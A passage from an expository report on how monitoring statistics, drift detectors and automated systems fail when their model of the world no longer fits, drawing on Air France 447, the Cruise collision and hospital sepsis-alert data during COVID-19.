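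The cumulative sum detects drift sooner without raising more false alarms. With unit noise and no drift, a reading exceeds the simple threshold of 3 about once in 740 hours, while David Siegmund's standard approximation gives about 940 hours between false alarms for the cumulative sum. But noise narrows the gap between the tests when there is drift, because a random peak can cross the simple threshold early. By hour 19, at least one reading is more likely than not to have crossed it. An operator might still dismiss a single high reading if the next few are lower.

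The cumulative sum can miss changes too. A permanent rise of 0.4 is below the reference value, so without noise it adds nothing to the sum. The test also fails if the aid keeps relearning what is normal. If the aid resets its baseline to the current reading every five hours, the drift never takes a reading more than 0.5 above the baseline, so the sum stays at 0 however far the true value moves. Monthly relearning hid the growing leak in the reservoir in a similar way.

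Thresholds can also test the model itself. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, set the threshold on a reading's p-value, which is the total probability the model gives to results no more likely than that reading. They prove that if the model is right and the readings are independent, alerting on p-values up to β produces on average at most β*N* alerts in *N* readings. A million readings with β at 0.001 should therefore produce no more than about 1,000 alerts. If there are several thousand, the model probably no longer fits, and Bridges and colleagues recommend refitting it.

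A normal number of alerts is much weaker evidence that the model is right. A single reading of 2.5 has a p-value of about 0.022 in the sensor model, so it would not trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.001, but the average of the five readings has a p-value of about 0.000014 and would trigger one. The designer has to decide in advance which quantity to test.

### Why a pattern matcher has no entry for a new condition

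A pattern-matching alert compares data with stored or learned examples of known problems. Bridges and colleagues describe the first line of defence in computer security as precise rules for known attack patterns, with the weakness that they miss some attacks.

The sensor example shows why. A matcher with one pattern at 0 and another at 4 has no entry for a condition at 2.5. If it must choose the nearest pattern, it reports a fault, because 2.5 is closer to 4 than to 0. If it accepts only matches within a distance of 1, it reports nothing, which the operator may take to mean that nothing is wrong. A learned classifier with the same two classes has the same limitation, since it has to divide its probability between them.

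Designers can add an alert for data that match no pattern. This helps with a reading of 2.5, but it is a test of fit like Laskey's, and someone still has to choose how poor a match must be to trigger the alert. The alert does not help when a new problem produces data very similar to an old one's. Once investigators understand the new problem, they can add a pattern for it, but that helps only with later occurrences.

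### A change that the remaining data cannot reveal

Suppose a factory has two possible warning signs, cues A and B. Each appears on 10 per cent of shifts, independently of the other. Harm used to follow A and never occurred without it, so the designers built a filter that passes A to the decision aid and drops B. Then a change in the machinery makes harm follow B instead. Both cues still appear as often as before and in the same kind of pattern over time.

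| In 1,000 shifts, on average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with cue A, and so alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts followed by harm | 100 | 10 |
| False alerts | 0 | 90 |
| Harmful shifts without an alert | 0 | 90 |

The aid now misses nine harmful shifts in ten, but each possible sequence of A is as probable as it was before the change. Any test on the record of A is a rule for which sequences trigger an alarm. The probability of an alarm is the total probability of those sequences, so it has not changed either, and a better algorithm or a longer record of A cannot alter this.

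Outcome data would reveal the change. Suppose harm followed A 90 per cent of the time before the change, rather than always, and 10 per cent afterwards. Each A-shift without harm is nine times as probable after the change as before it. Three in a row multiply the odds of a change by 729, and collecting them takes about 30 shifts. But if the staff respond to each alert and prevent the harm, a harmless A-shift is no longer evidence of a change, so someone needs to record whether the danger was real.

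Access to B has a different effect, as the next table shows for the original example.

| Data available | Can a test detect the change? | Can the aid predict harm afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| A and B | No, because the two cues behave as before | No |
| A and outcomes | Yes | No, because A is now unrelated to harm |
| A, B and outcomes | Yes | Yes, after relearning |

Access to B alone would be enough if B's own behaviour changed. It did change at the reservoir, where the dropped pump-off readings could have exposed the crack without any record of past harm.

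### Published limits on detection

The change from A to B is a concept shift, which data-stream researchers call "real drift". They call a change in the inputs "virtual drift" (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) concludes that without outcome labels a detector can find virtual drift, with or without real drift, but not real drift alone. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), engineers use such detectors anyway because they assume that the inputs and their relation to the outcome often change together. That assumption may be reasonable in a particular setting, but somebody has to check it there.

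Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts a number on the limit. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the two. If the old and new situations are equally likely beforehand, a detector that uses only scores computed from the inputs can classify them with a balanced accuracy of at most

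½(1 + δ)

The limit is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss, when δ is 0, and rises to 55 per cent when δ is 0.1. The result also covers cumulative sums of the inputs if δ is measured over the whole sequence. If cue A kept its usual frequency but began to arrive in runs, δ would be above 0 and a test on the order of the readings might detect the change.

Sanderink acknowledges that the basic impossibility was already known and applies it to a program that ranks shares. The program's rankings became useless or slightly worse than useless in 2021 and 2024, while controls based on market volatility detected nothing unusual. Averaging uncertainty scores over many shares has limited benefit because the scores move together. Under Sanderink's variance formula, the average of 100 scores with a correlation of 0.25 is about as noisy as the average of four independent ones.

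The paper also reports detection scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged scores reached 0.955 on large sets of deliberately corrupted images, but fell to exactly 0.500 when only the labels had changed, because the images were identical. On the shares, they were about 0.55, compared with 0.796 for a monitor that used early outcomes. The paper is a single-author preprint based on simulated trading in at most 100 shares, so the share results may not apply to other settings, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

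Detecting a pure concept shift requires outcome data, but outcome data may not be enough. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) call a detector universal if, given enough data of any kind, it raises correct alarms with high probability. They report that such a detector exists for changes in the inputs and argue that none exists for real drift. With one cue that is either present or absent, an analyst can compare the outcomes of A-shifts before and after a date. When inputs are continuous, exactly the same input may never recur, so the analyst must make assumptions about how similar inputs behave.

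Hinder and colleagues also warn against treating a model's error rate as a direct measure of drift. In the factory, a model that always predicts "no harm" is wrong on 10 per cent of shifts both before and after the change, so monitoring its error rate would not detect the change. The error rate can also rise when the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable. If a model errs on 5 per cent of easy cases and 30 per cent of hard ones, its error rate rises from 7.5 to 17.5 per cent when hard cases grow from a tenth to half of the total.

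### Detectors of harmful shift

A user may care more about that rise in errors than about whether it meets the definition of real drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) designed a test to detect such a rise, and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes and extends it. The original test uses the true outcome of each case to track the average error since the model went into use. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of that average exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the earlier error plus a tolerance. The designer can cap the probability that the test ever raises a false alarm, whatever type of shift occurs.

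An average over the whole period responds slowly to a rise in errors after a long good record. Suppose a model's error rate is 5 per cent for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 25 per cent, and the tolerance is an increase of 5 percentage points. The average passes 10 per cent only after another 334 cases, even without the statistical margins. After 10,000 cases at 5 per cent, it takes 3,334. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same running average and controls false alarms in a similar way, but also aims to shorten the average delay.

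Amoukou and colleagues propose a detector that works without outcomes during use. They train a second model to estimate the first model's errors from its inputs, and choose a cut-off that separates high-error cases from the rest. The detector then tracks the proportion of cases above the cut-off. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases flagged in error do not become more common than in the original data. They do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments.

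The detector is not guaranteed to find a harmful shift. In the factory, the second model would also receive only cue A, so the proportion of flagged cases would stay the same while the aid's error rate rose from 0 to 18 per cent. Amoukou and colleagues created artificial shifts by bringing back groups of cases they had left out of training. The detector found 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. When they trained income models on census data from single American states and applied them to other states and years, it found 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, and about 2 per cent of its alarms were false. An alarm from this detector is therefore fairly good evidence of trouble, but it misses too many harmful shifts for the absence of an alarm to be good evidence that the model still works.

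### Mutual Information Surprise

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, propose a measure for systems in changing environments. They argue that older measures respond to the wrong things. Shannon surprise, −log P(*y* | *x*), is high whenever an outcome *y* is improbable given the input *x*. For example, it is high wherever a dart lands on a uniform dartboard, because each spot is improbable, even though nobody learns anything from the throw.

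Bayesian surprise measures how far the data move the probabilities of the explanations in the model:

Σ P(explanation | data) × log[P(explanation | data)/P(explanation)]

Wang and colleagues object that Bayesian surprise becomes less responsive to new observations as data accumulate. The sensor example supports this objection. The first five readings raise the probability of a fault from 1 to 99.6 per cent, a Bayesian surprise of 4.6 in natural logarithms. Five more readings with the same average add only 0.0045, although the model now fits the data worse, because almost all the probability has already shifted to a fault.

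Their alternative uses mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of the input reduces uncertainty about the outcome. They estimate it from the first *n* observations, estimate it again after *m* more, and subtract. If the true mutual information is constant, the difference should stay within these limits with a probability of at least 1 − ρ:

log(*n* + *m*) − log *n* ± √(2*m* log(2/ρ)) × log(*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*)

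An advantage of the measure is that the inputs can change without causing an alarm. In one simulation, the outcome was the last digit of a number. The measure stayed within its limits when the program moved on to larger numbers under the same rule, but fell below them when random digits replaced the outcomes.

The limits depend on strong assumptions: the observations are independent, the first *n* are representative, *m* is much smaller than *n*, and *n* is much smaller than the number of possible inputs and outcomes. The last-digit simulations began with 100 observations and mostly had only ten possible outcomes, so Wang and colleagues had to replace the first part of the formula. In one scenario *m* also grew as large as *n*. The simulations are therefore only a loose check on the theorem.

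A constant amount of mutual information is also a questionable definition of normal. If cue A appears on half of all shifts and the rule "harm follows A" reverses to "harm follows the absence of A", the mutual information stays the same, because each rule makes the outcome perfectly predictable from the cue. But an aid that still uses the old rule is now wrong every time. The test would probably give an alarm anyway, because it pools old and new data that contradict each other. With 100 old observations, evenly balanced data and ρ at 0.1, the measure crosses its lower limit after 16 reversed observations.

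The measure can also give an alarm when nothing is wrong. Wang and colleagues had their program observe the same correct pair of numbers 100 times, and the measure fell below its limit. Such an alarm is useful for a robot that chooses its own experiments, because the robot should stop repeating them. A decision aid that reads a fixed sensor might give the same alarm after an uneventful week. The measure also requires outcomes, which the aid's existing data lack, so it could not detect the change from A to B.

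Wang and colleagues also tested the measure as part of a policy for mapping simulated pollution. Adding the policy to the sampling methods reduced their average error by 24 to 76 per cent. It also did much better than a policy that discarded old data whenever its total Shannon surprise passed 2.3, but this was a weak comparison because two ordinary readings are enough to pass that limit. Under a correct model with unit Gaussian noise, each reading adds about 1.4 on average. Page's cumulative-sum test avoids this build-up by subtracting a reference value at each step, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

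## Accident reports: automation that acted correctly for the wrong situation

The reservoir and the factory are invented, so anyone can compare the aid's output with the truth. After a real accident, investigators must work out what data the automation received, what it did with them and what the people in charge could see. French investigators did this in great detail for Air France flight 447. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

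### Ice in the airspeed probes

The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) from BEA, France's civil aviation investigation authority, traces the accident to ice crystals that probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers compare with the pressure of the surrounding air to calculate the airspeed.

The A330 has three airspeed systems, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle value. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. This protects the aircraft against one bad probe, but not against ice that blocks several probes at once.

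The BEA gives an example of how a blocked probe affects an A330's calculations. The aircraft is flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind when ice causes the Mach reading to fall to 0.3 and the airspeed reading to fall from 272 knots to 97. The computers calculate the wind by subtracting the aircraft's speed through the air from its speed over the ground. The ground speed is still 431 knots, but the calculated speed through the air is now only 182 knots. The computers subtract correctly and get a tailwind of 249 knots, although the aircraft is still flying into a 30-knot headwind.

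On flight 447, the airspeed readings failed at about 2:10:05 Universal Time. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were in charge. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic engine control. The flight controls switched from "normal law", which prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, to "alternate law", which does not. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep for the wings to produce enough lift.

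Handing control to the pilots was a reasonable response to unreliable data. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again about a minute after the failure began. In a BEA simulation of the first 54 seconds, an aircraft with no pilot input rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose instead. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

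### A warning that stopped during the stall

In alternate law, the A330 still warns of a stall with a synthetic voice saying "Stall, stall", followed by a cricket sound. The warning computer compares the highest valid angle-of-attack reading with a threshold that depends on the Mach number. But when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers reasoned that the angle sensors need enough airflow to work, and they wanted to prevent false warnings.

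This rule is a relevance filter based on the assumption that a measured speed below 60 knots means too little air is flowing past the angle sensors. That assumption is sensible for an aircraft starting its take-off run, but flight 447 was high above the ocean.

The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51 and went on for 54 seconds. By then the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. All the recorded speeds became invalid, and the warning stopped. The pilots now heard no stall warning, just as they would in normal flight.

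The last values on the flight recorder illustrate how misleading a very low airspeed reading could be. The aircraft was moving over the ground at 107 knots and descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, it was therefore moving through the air at about 150 knots. But the air was coming from below at a steep angle, and a forward-facing probe measures such a flow badly.

The angle sensors may also have been less accurate in these conditions, so the designers had some reason to be cautious. But every valid angle reading from then until the end of the flight was above 35 degrees. The highest warning thresholds that the BEA mentions are about 10 degrees, so even a very inaccurate reading would have been enough to identify the stall.

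The filter also made the warning respond backwards to the pilot's inputs. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell and the measured speed rose, so the angle readings became valid again and the warning returned. Raising the nose could make it stop. After 2:11:45 the warning restarted ten times, and the BEA found that two of these restarts coincided with a nose-up input.

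False speeds had already interfered with the warning in a different way. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second. The BEA calculates that it should have continued until about 2:10:15.5 and sounded again between 2:10:17 and 2:10:19. The warning threshold is higher at low Mach numbers, and the three Mach readings had probably fallen so low that the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the true angle.

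The stall warning had already sounded for 54 seconds when the 60-knot rule silenced it, so the rule did not cause the stall. The BEA thinks the warning's stopping and starting made the situation harder for the captain to analyse when he returned, although by then it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft. The accident is therefore good evidence that a filter can remove a critical warning, but not that a continuous warning would have saved this flight.

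### Flight directors that returned by themselves

A flight director calculates how the pilot should move the aircraft's nose and wings to reach a chosen target, such as an altitude or a rate of climb. It shows this as green bars in the middle of the main flight display, and the pilot follows them. When the airspeed readings failed, the bars disappeared, but the flight directors remained switched on. The bars could therefore come back without crew action, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until somebody pressed a button.

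The flight director bars return when two airspeed readings are similar. This assumes that readings which agree are probably right, but two blocked probes can give the same false speed. The aircraft's situation had also changed by the time two good readings agreed. The BEA reconstructed the bars' appearances as follows.

| Time | Vertical target | Aircraft's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruise altitude | Climbing, with its nose rising |
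| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | Climbing fast while the second pilot asks for a descent |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Above 37,000 feet and still climbing |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Stall warning sounds from 2:10:51 |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | Falling in a full stall |

Nobody had planned the flight director's target, a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate three seconds before the bars returned, which suggests that the flight director set its target to the current climb rate. Its instructions suited an aircraft that was meant to climb and had enough speed to do so, but Flight 447 needed to descend.

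A small text display showed that the target had changed, but neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA points out that the pilots would have found this display difficult to read with so much else to do. It also suggests that the bars' disappearance made them more credible when they came back, because a pilot could reasonably take their return to mean they were valid.

The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so investigators had to reconstruct it, as AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) explains. One of the three airspeeds used in the calculation was only partly known, so for some periods the BEA could give only the highest possible position. The headline's "slavishly" is stronger than the BEA's conclusion that the pilot "likely attempted to track" the bar.

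### What the crew perceived

The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect several blocked probes at once, and it worked. But the pilots' message screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, with no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum.

Another display, the arrow beside the speed scale, may have been misleading. It shows how fast the aircraft will be flying in ten seconds if the present trend continues. When ice cleared from a probe, the measured speed jumped back up, and the arrow was calculated as if the aircraft had accelerated. According to the BEA's calculations, this could have happened around the time the stall warning began, when the aircraft was in fact losing speed.

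The BEA can establish most of what the aircraft and its controls did, but its explanations of the pilots' behaviour are less certain because none of the three survived.

| Established from recordings and calculation | The BEA's inference |
|---|---|
| The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and neither co-pilot mentioned it | They may not have recognised it, or may have thought it was false |
| The pilot flying reduced thrust, and later said he had the impression that they had speed | He may have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast |
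| On his display, the aircraft symbol stayed close to the flight director bar | He probably tried to follow the bar |
| The warning stopped and started as the nose moved | On at least two occasions he appears to have reacted to its return by pulling back |

The first climb is harder to explain. The BEA offers several possible reasons, including surprise, a wish to get above the cloud and concentration on the aircraft's roll, but doesn't choose between them. The flight director's guidance cannot explain the first nose-up inputs, because its bars showed the cruise altitude until they disappeared.

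### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultants Exponent. The pedestrian had stopped in traffic while crossing against the signal, and a car with a human driver hit her first.

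Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before that first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that she then fell out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that detects objects with laser light. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

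The software now had to either stay where it was or pull over. Cruise explained in its recall filing that this choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the collision seemed. The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision, so it pulled over to get out of traffic, which would often be sensible after a side impact.

*How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the car moved about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath. It was already in the lane next to the kerb but did not detect this because of an error in its estimate of its own position. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so they had no effect on the decision to move. Exponent found no fault in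 the sensors or the maintenance.

In one respect this is a clearer example than flight 447, because the car had working sensors and full control of its movement. But the software misread one event within a few seconds, whereas at the reservoir conditions might change over months until an old model no longer fits them. In describing the defect, Cruise mentioned pedestrians "positioned low on the ground", which suggests that the collision software handled that situation poorly.

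Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Koopman notes that both commissioned reports put safety engineering practices outside their scope, so they explain how the car came to pull over but not why the company's engineering process didn't catch the problem earlier.

### Eighteen aviation cases

One reason to compare several accidents is that a single one may be a freak event. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen incidents and accidents using a method that Woods calls "automation centered process tracing" in his slides. They followed the automation's behaviour through each event to see how mismatches develop between the actual situation and the roles of people and machines, and how people and machines resolve them.

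Automated systems can limit, counteract or override the crew's attempts to fix a problem. One system can also hide another's error by compensating for it, so the flight may look normal while the aircraft moves into an unusual state that is harder to recover from.

Safeguards against automation failures can also fail. If a safeguard misses a problem, the crew may take longer to diagnose it, and a false alert can lead them to act wrongly. Connections between systems can also turn equipment meant as a backup into a single point of failure. Flight 447 had three airspeed systems, but ice affected all three, and both the stall warning and the flight directors depended on their readings.

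Other findings are that crews may be unsure which system has authority over which function, and that changes in the automation's settings can be hidden from them. The automation may return control to the pilots late and abruptly. Problems with automation can also speed up events, or occur when the crew is already busy and has less time than usual to diagnose them.

Rayo and colleagues describe crews as central to recovery. Pilots resolve the automation's misbehaviour by reconfiguring it, for example by turning a system off or changing its data source. This counts against the idea that people are merely the least reliable part of an automated cockpit, but the slides do not show how many of the eighteen crews succeeded.

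Reconfiguration can also make things worse when the crew doesn't know what has failed. On flight 447, the second co-pilot switched the right-hand display to a different source of airspeed data, apparently to give his colleague a valid reading. This was a sensible type of remedy, but he lacked the information he needed to apply it. The original source was about to recover and the new one was still wrong, so the switch prolonged the false display.

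### Human error or automation failure

The BEA's summary lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the inconsistency in the measured airspeeds, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. The analysis later in the report criticises the messages, the flight directors and the stall warning, and states that other crews could also be expected not to react to the first stall warning. Someone who read only the list would miss these findings and probably call the accident human error.

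This disagreement is old. The NASA report *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* considered whether problems with cockpit automation came from too much automation or from human error. Van Paassen and colleagues' distinction between basic and design-induced failure adds a third possibility. On flight 447, the blocked probes were a basic failure, and the 60-knot rule was a design-induced one because it worked as designed and still failed the crew.

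Another classification focuses on the user. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This seems to fit a pilot who follows the flight director while a stall warning sounds, although the stall warning was also automated and the crew may have trusted it too little. The term describes how the pilot may have treated one device, but doesn't explain why he believed that device and not the other.

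The term is even less useful for the Cruise collision, since the car had no driver who could rely on it too much. Woods's phrase "strong and wrong", from his work with Dekker, fits better. It describes automation that has a great deal of authority and acts wrongly. A flight director has no authority over the controls, so it could do harm only through a pilot who followed its advice.

These labels affect what people do next. An airline that blames the pilots will probably change its training, while a manufacturer that blames the 60-knot rule will look at the warning's design. Both may be right, because the pilots' actions and the design each contributed. For a study of invalid world models, the false assumption, the data it excluded and the action that followed are more informative than the labels.

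### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know how the flight ended, so they can pick out the important evidence more easily. Anyone who reads the report on flight 447 knows that the aircraft was stalling, but the crew had to work this out at night, with false or missing readings and an altitude alert that sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. A simple account of the 60-knot rule makes the problem look much clearer than it was in the cockpit.

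Accident reports also leave out similar events that ended well. The BEA partly corrected for this by studying thirteen other cases in which A330s or A340s had airspeed problems during cruise. The pilots generally kept the nose at its cruise angle or descended, and no flight strayed dangerously from its path. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and almost all the crews that heard it found it surprising and irrelevant.

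Those thirteen crews show that a failure of this kind need not lead to a crash. Doubts about the stall warning were common even among crews that landed safely, which complicates the explanation of flight 447. Because these flights ended safely, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk to be under control, even though crews were not using the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed.

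The BEA's thirteen cases leave out at least one such event, a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, because the BEA had no report from the crew. After ice blocked at least two probes on that flight, both pilots pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

Comparing accidents with normal flights can also change how important a mistake looks. KUNC's *Air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011) describes a study group that examined thousands of normal flights and hundreds with incidents or accidents. Safety auditors had observed manual flying errors on one in four normal flights. If such errors appeared in half of all accidents, they would be only twice as common in accidents as on normal flights.

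The number of successful recoveries could be very large. Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* reports about 35.2 million flights that year. Suppose, for illustration, that automation acted on a false assumption on one flight in 10,000, and that crews corrected it in 999 cases out of 1,000. There would be 3,520 such events in the year, and three or four would end in an accident. Investigators would study those few in detail, while the more than 3,500 recoveries might be recorded only in a maintenance log.

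## Observation of alerting systems in use: hospitals, public health and computer operations

Researchers who observe an alerting system in daily use, unlike accident investigators, can count every alert, whatever happened next. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually clear case for them because hospitals' patient populations changed within weeks while much of the software stayed the same.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

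Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. By 2020, many American hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the medical-records company Epic Systems. It scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score reaches a set limit. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted these alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

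| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and third rows, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations and that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts. The drop of 3,525 patients accounts for only part of the increase, because even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14 per cent (953/6,634). The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

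These counts measure the burden on staff, not the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy. Alerts can become more frequent and more reliable at the same time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) describes a sepsis model that caught 62 per cent of cases and gave no alert for 87.6 per cent of the other patients. Only 3.3 per cent of hospital stays involved sepsis, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis became twice as common and the model's detection and false-alert rates stayed the same, it would give about 12 per cent more alerts, and the proportion that were correct would rise from 14.5 to 26 per cent.

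The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to spurious alerts and write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. They describe a concept shift, in which a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often had a viral cause. One of them chairs the committee that made the decision, so they were well informed but not independent. Their letter gives no count of false alerts. Wong and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the letter, report that the university paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many, and say only that a shift could have been the reason.

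It is also unclear what should count as a false alert. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found that 28.2 per cent of hospital stays with a positive COVID-19 test at five Massachusetts hospitals involved sepsis associated with the virus. An alert for such a patient could be right about sepsis and still lead to the wrong response, because hospitals designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. The reservoir aid made a similar mistake when it detected a real water shortfall but recommended a second pump.

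The sepsis model had problems before the pandemic too. University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis algorithm on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often gave false alarms. A hospital that blamed COVID-19 for every bad alert in April 2020 would probably have been wrong to expect the model to work well afterwards.

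Later work suggests that such tools may rely on the judgement of the staff they are supposed to warn. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a proprietary sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The model may have been inferring doctors' suspicions from what they ordered. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites research in which, for up to 86 per cent of laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result. The world model of such a tool includes doctors' habits, which a new hospital policy can change abruptly.

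### Drift in clinical models since the pandemic

Clinical models can also deteriorate without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model that researchers trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms.

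In a larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration has used since January 2019. The score ranks more than five million patients by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The researchers recalculated it for each year from 2016 to 2020 and treated the top tenth of patients as high risk.

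| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk patients who did so | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of these cases that the score had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Overall accuracy did not change, because most patients are at low risk and the score still classified them correctly. Staff who followed up the patients it rated high-risk would have seen it perform worse, since a smaller proportion of those patients now went into hospital or died. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the score produced about 18,000 more false positives by the end of the period. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, before the pandemic.

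Much of this decline could have happened without any change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The score always flags a tenth of patients, however many are about to fall ill. If it had kept finding the same share of cases, the drop in hospital stays and deaths alone would have cut the 18.3 per cent to about 14.4. Kolla and colleagues give the drop in outcomes as one possible mechanism and changes in the inputs, such as fewer office visits, as another. Retraining the model without the inputs most likely to be responsible did not reduce the drift, which fits the first explanation better. But the pandemic also changed who went to hospital. A veteran correctly flagged as high-risk who stayed at home with a serious illness would count as a false positive.

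Kolla and colleagues also examined a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. It stayed between 2.6 and 2.9 per cent from 2018 to 2020, so a manager who watched only this measure would have had little reason to investigate. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion of false positives rose from 61 to 69 per cent.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for changes in hospital data without using outcomes. They trained a model on records from seven Toronto hospitals to predict deaths in hospital, then ran it on later records as if it were in service. A detector compared the model's predictions for new patients with its predictions for earlier ones. At one hospital, the detector found changes in how often staff ordered two blood tests.

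The detector found shifts in April 2020 when it examined 14 days at a time, but not when it compared pandemic patients as a whole with earlier patients. It also found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues cite the same change of test as an example of one that alters what a result means. Either the new test made little difference to the Toronto model or the detector missed the difference. A detector that doesn't use outcome data can't determine which, because some shifts don't appear in the inputs.

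### How hospitals monitor their models

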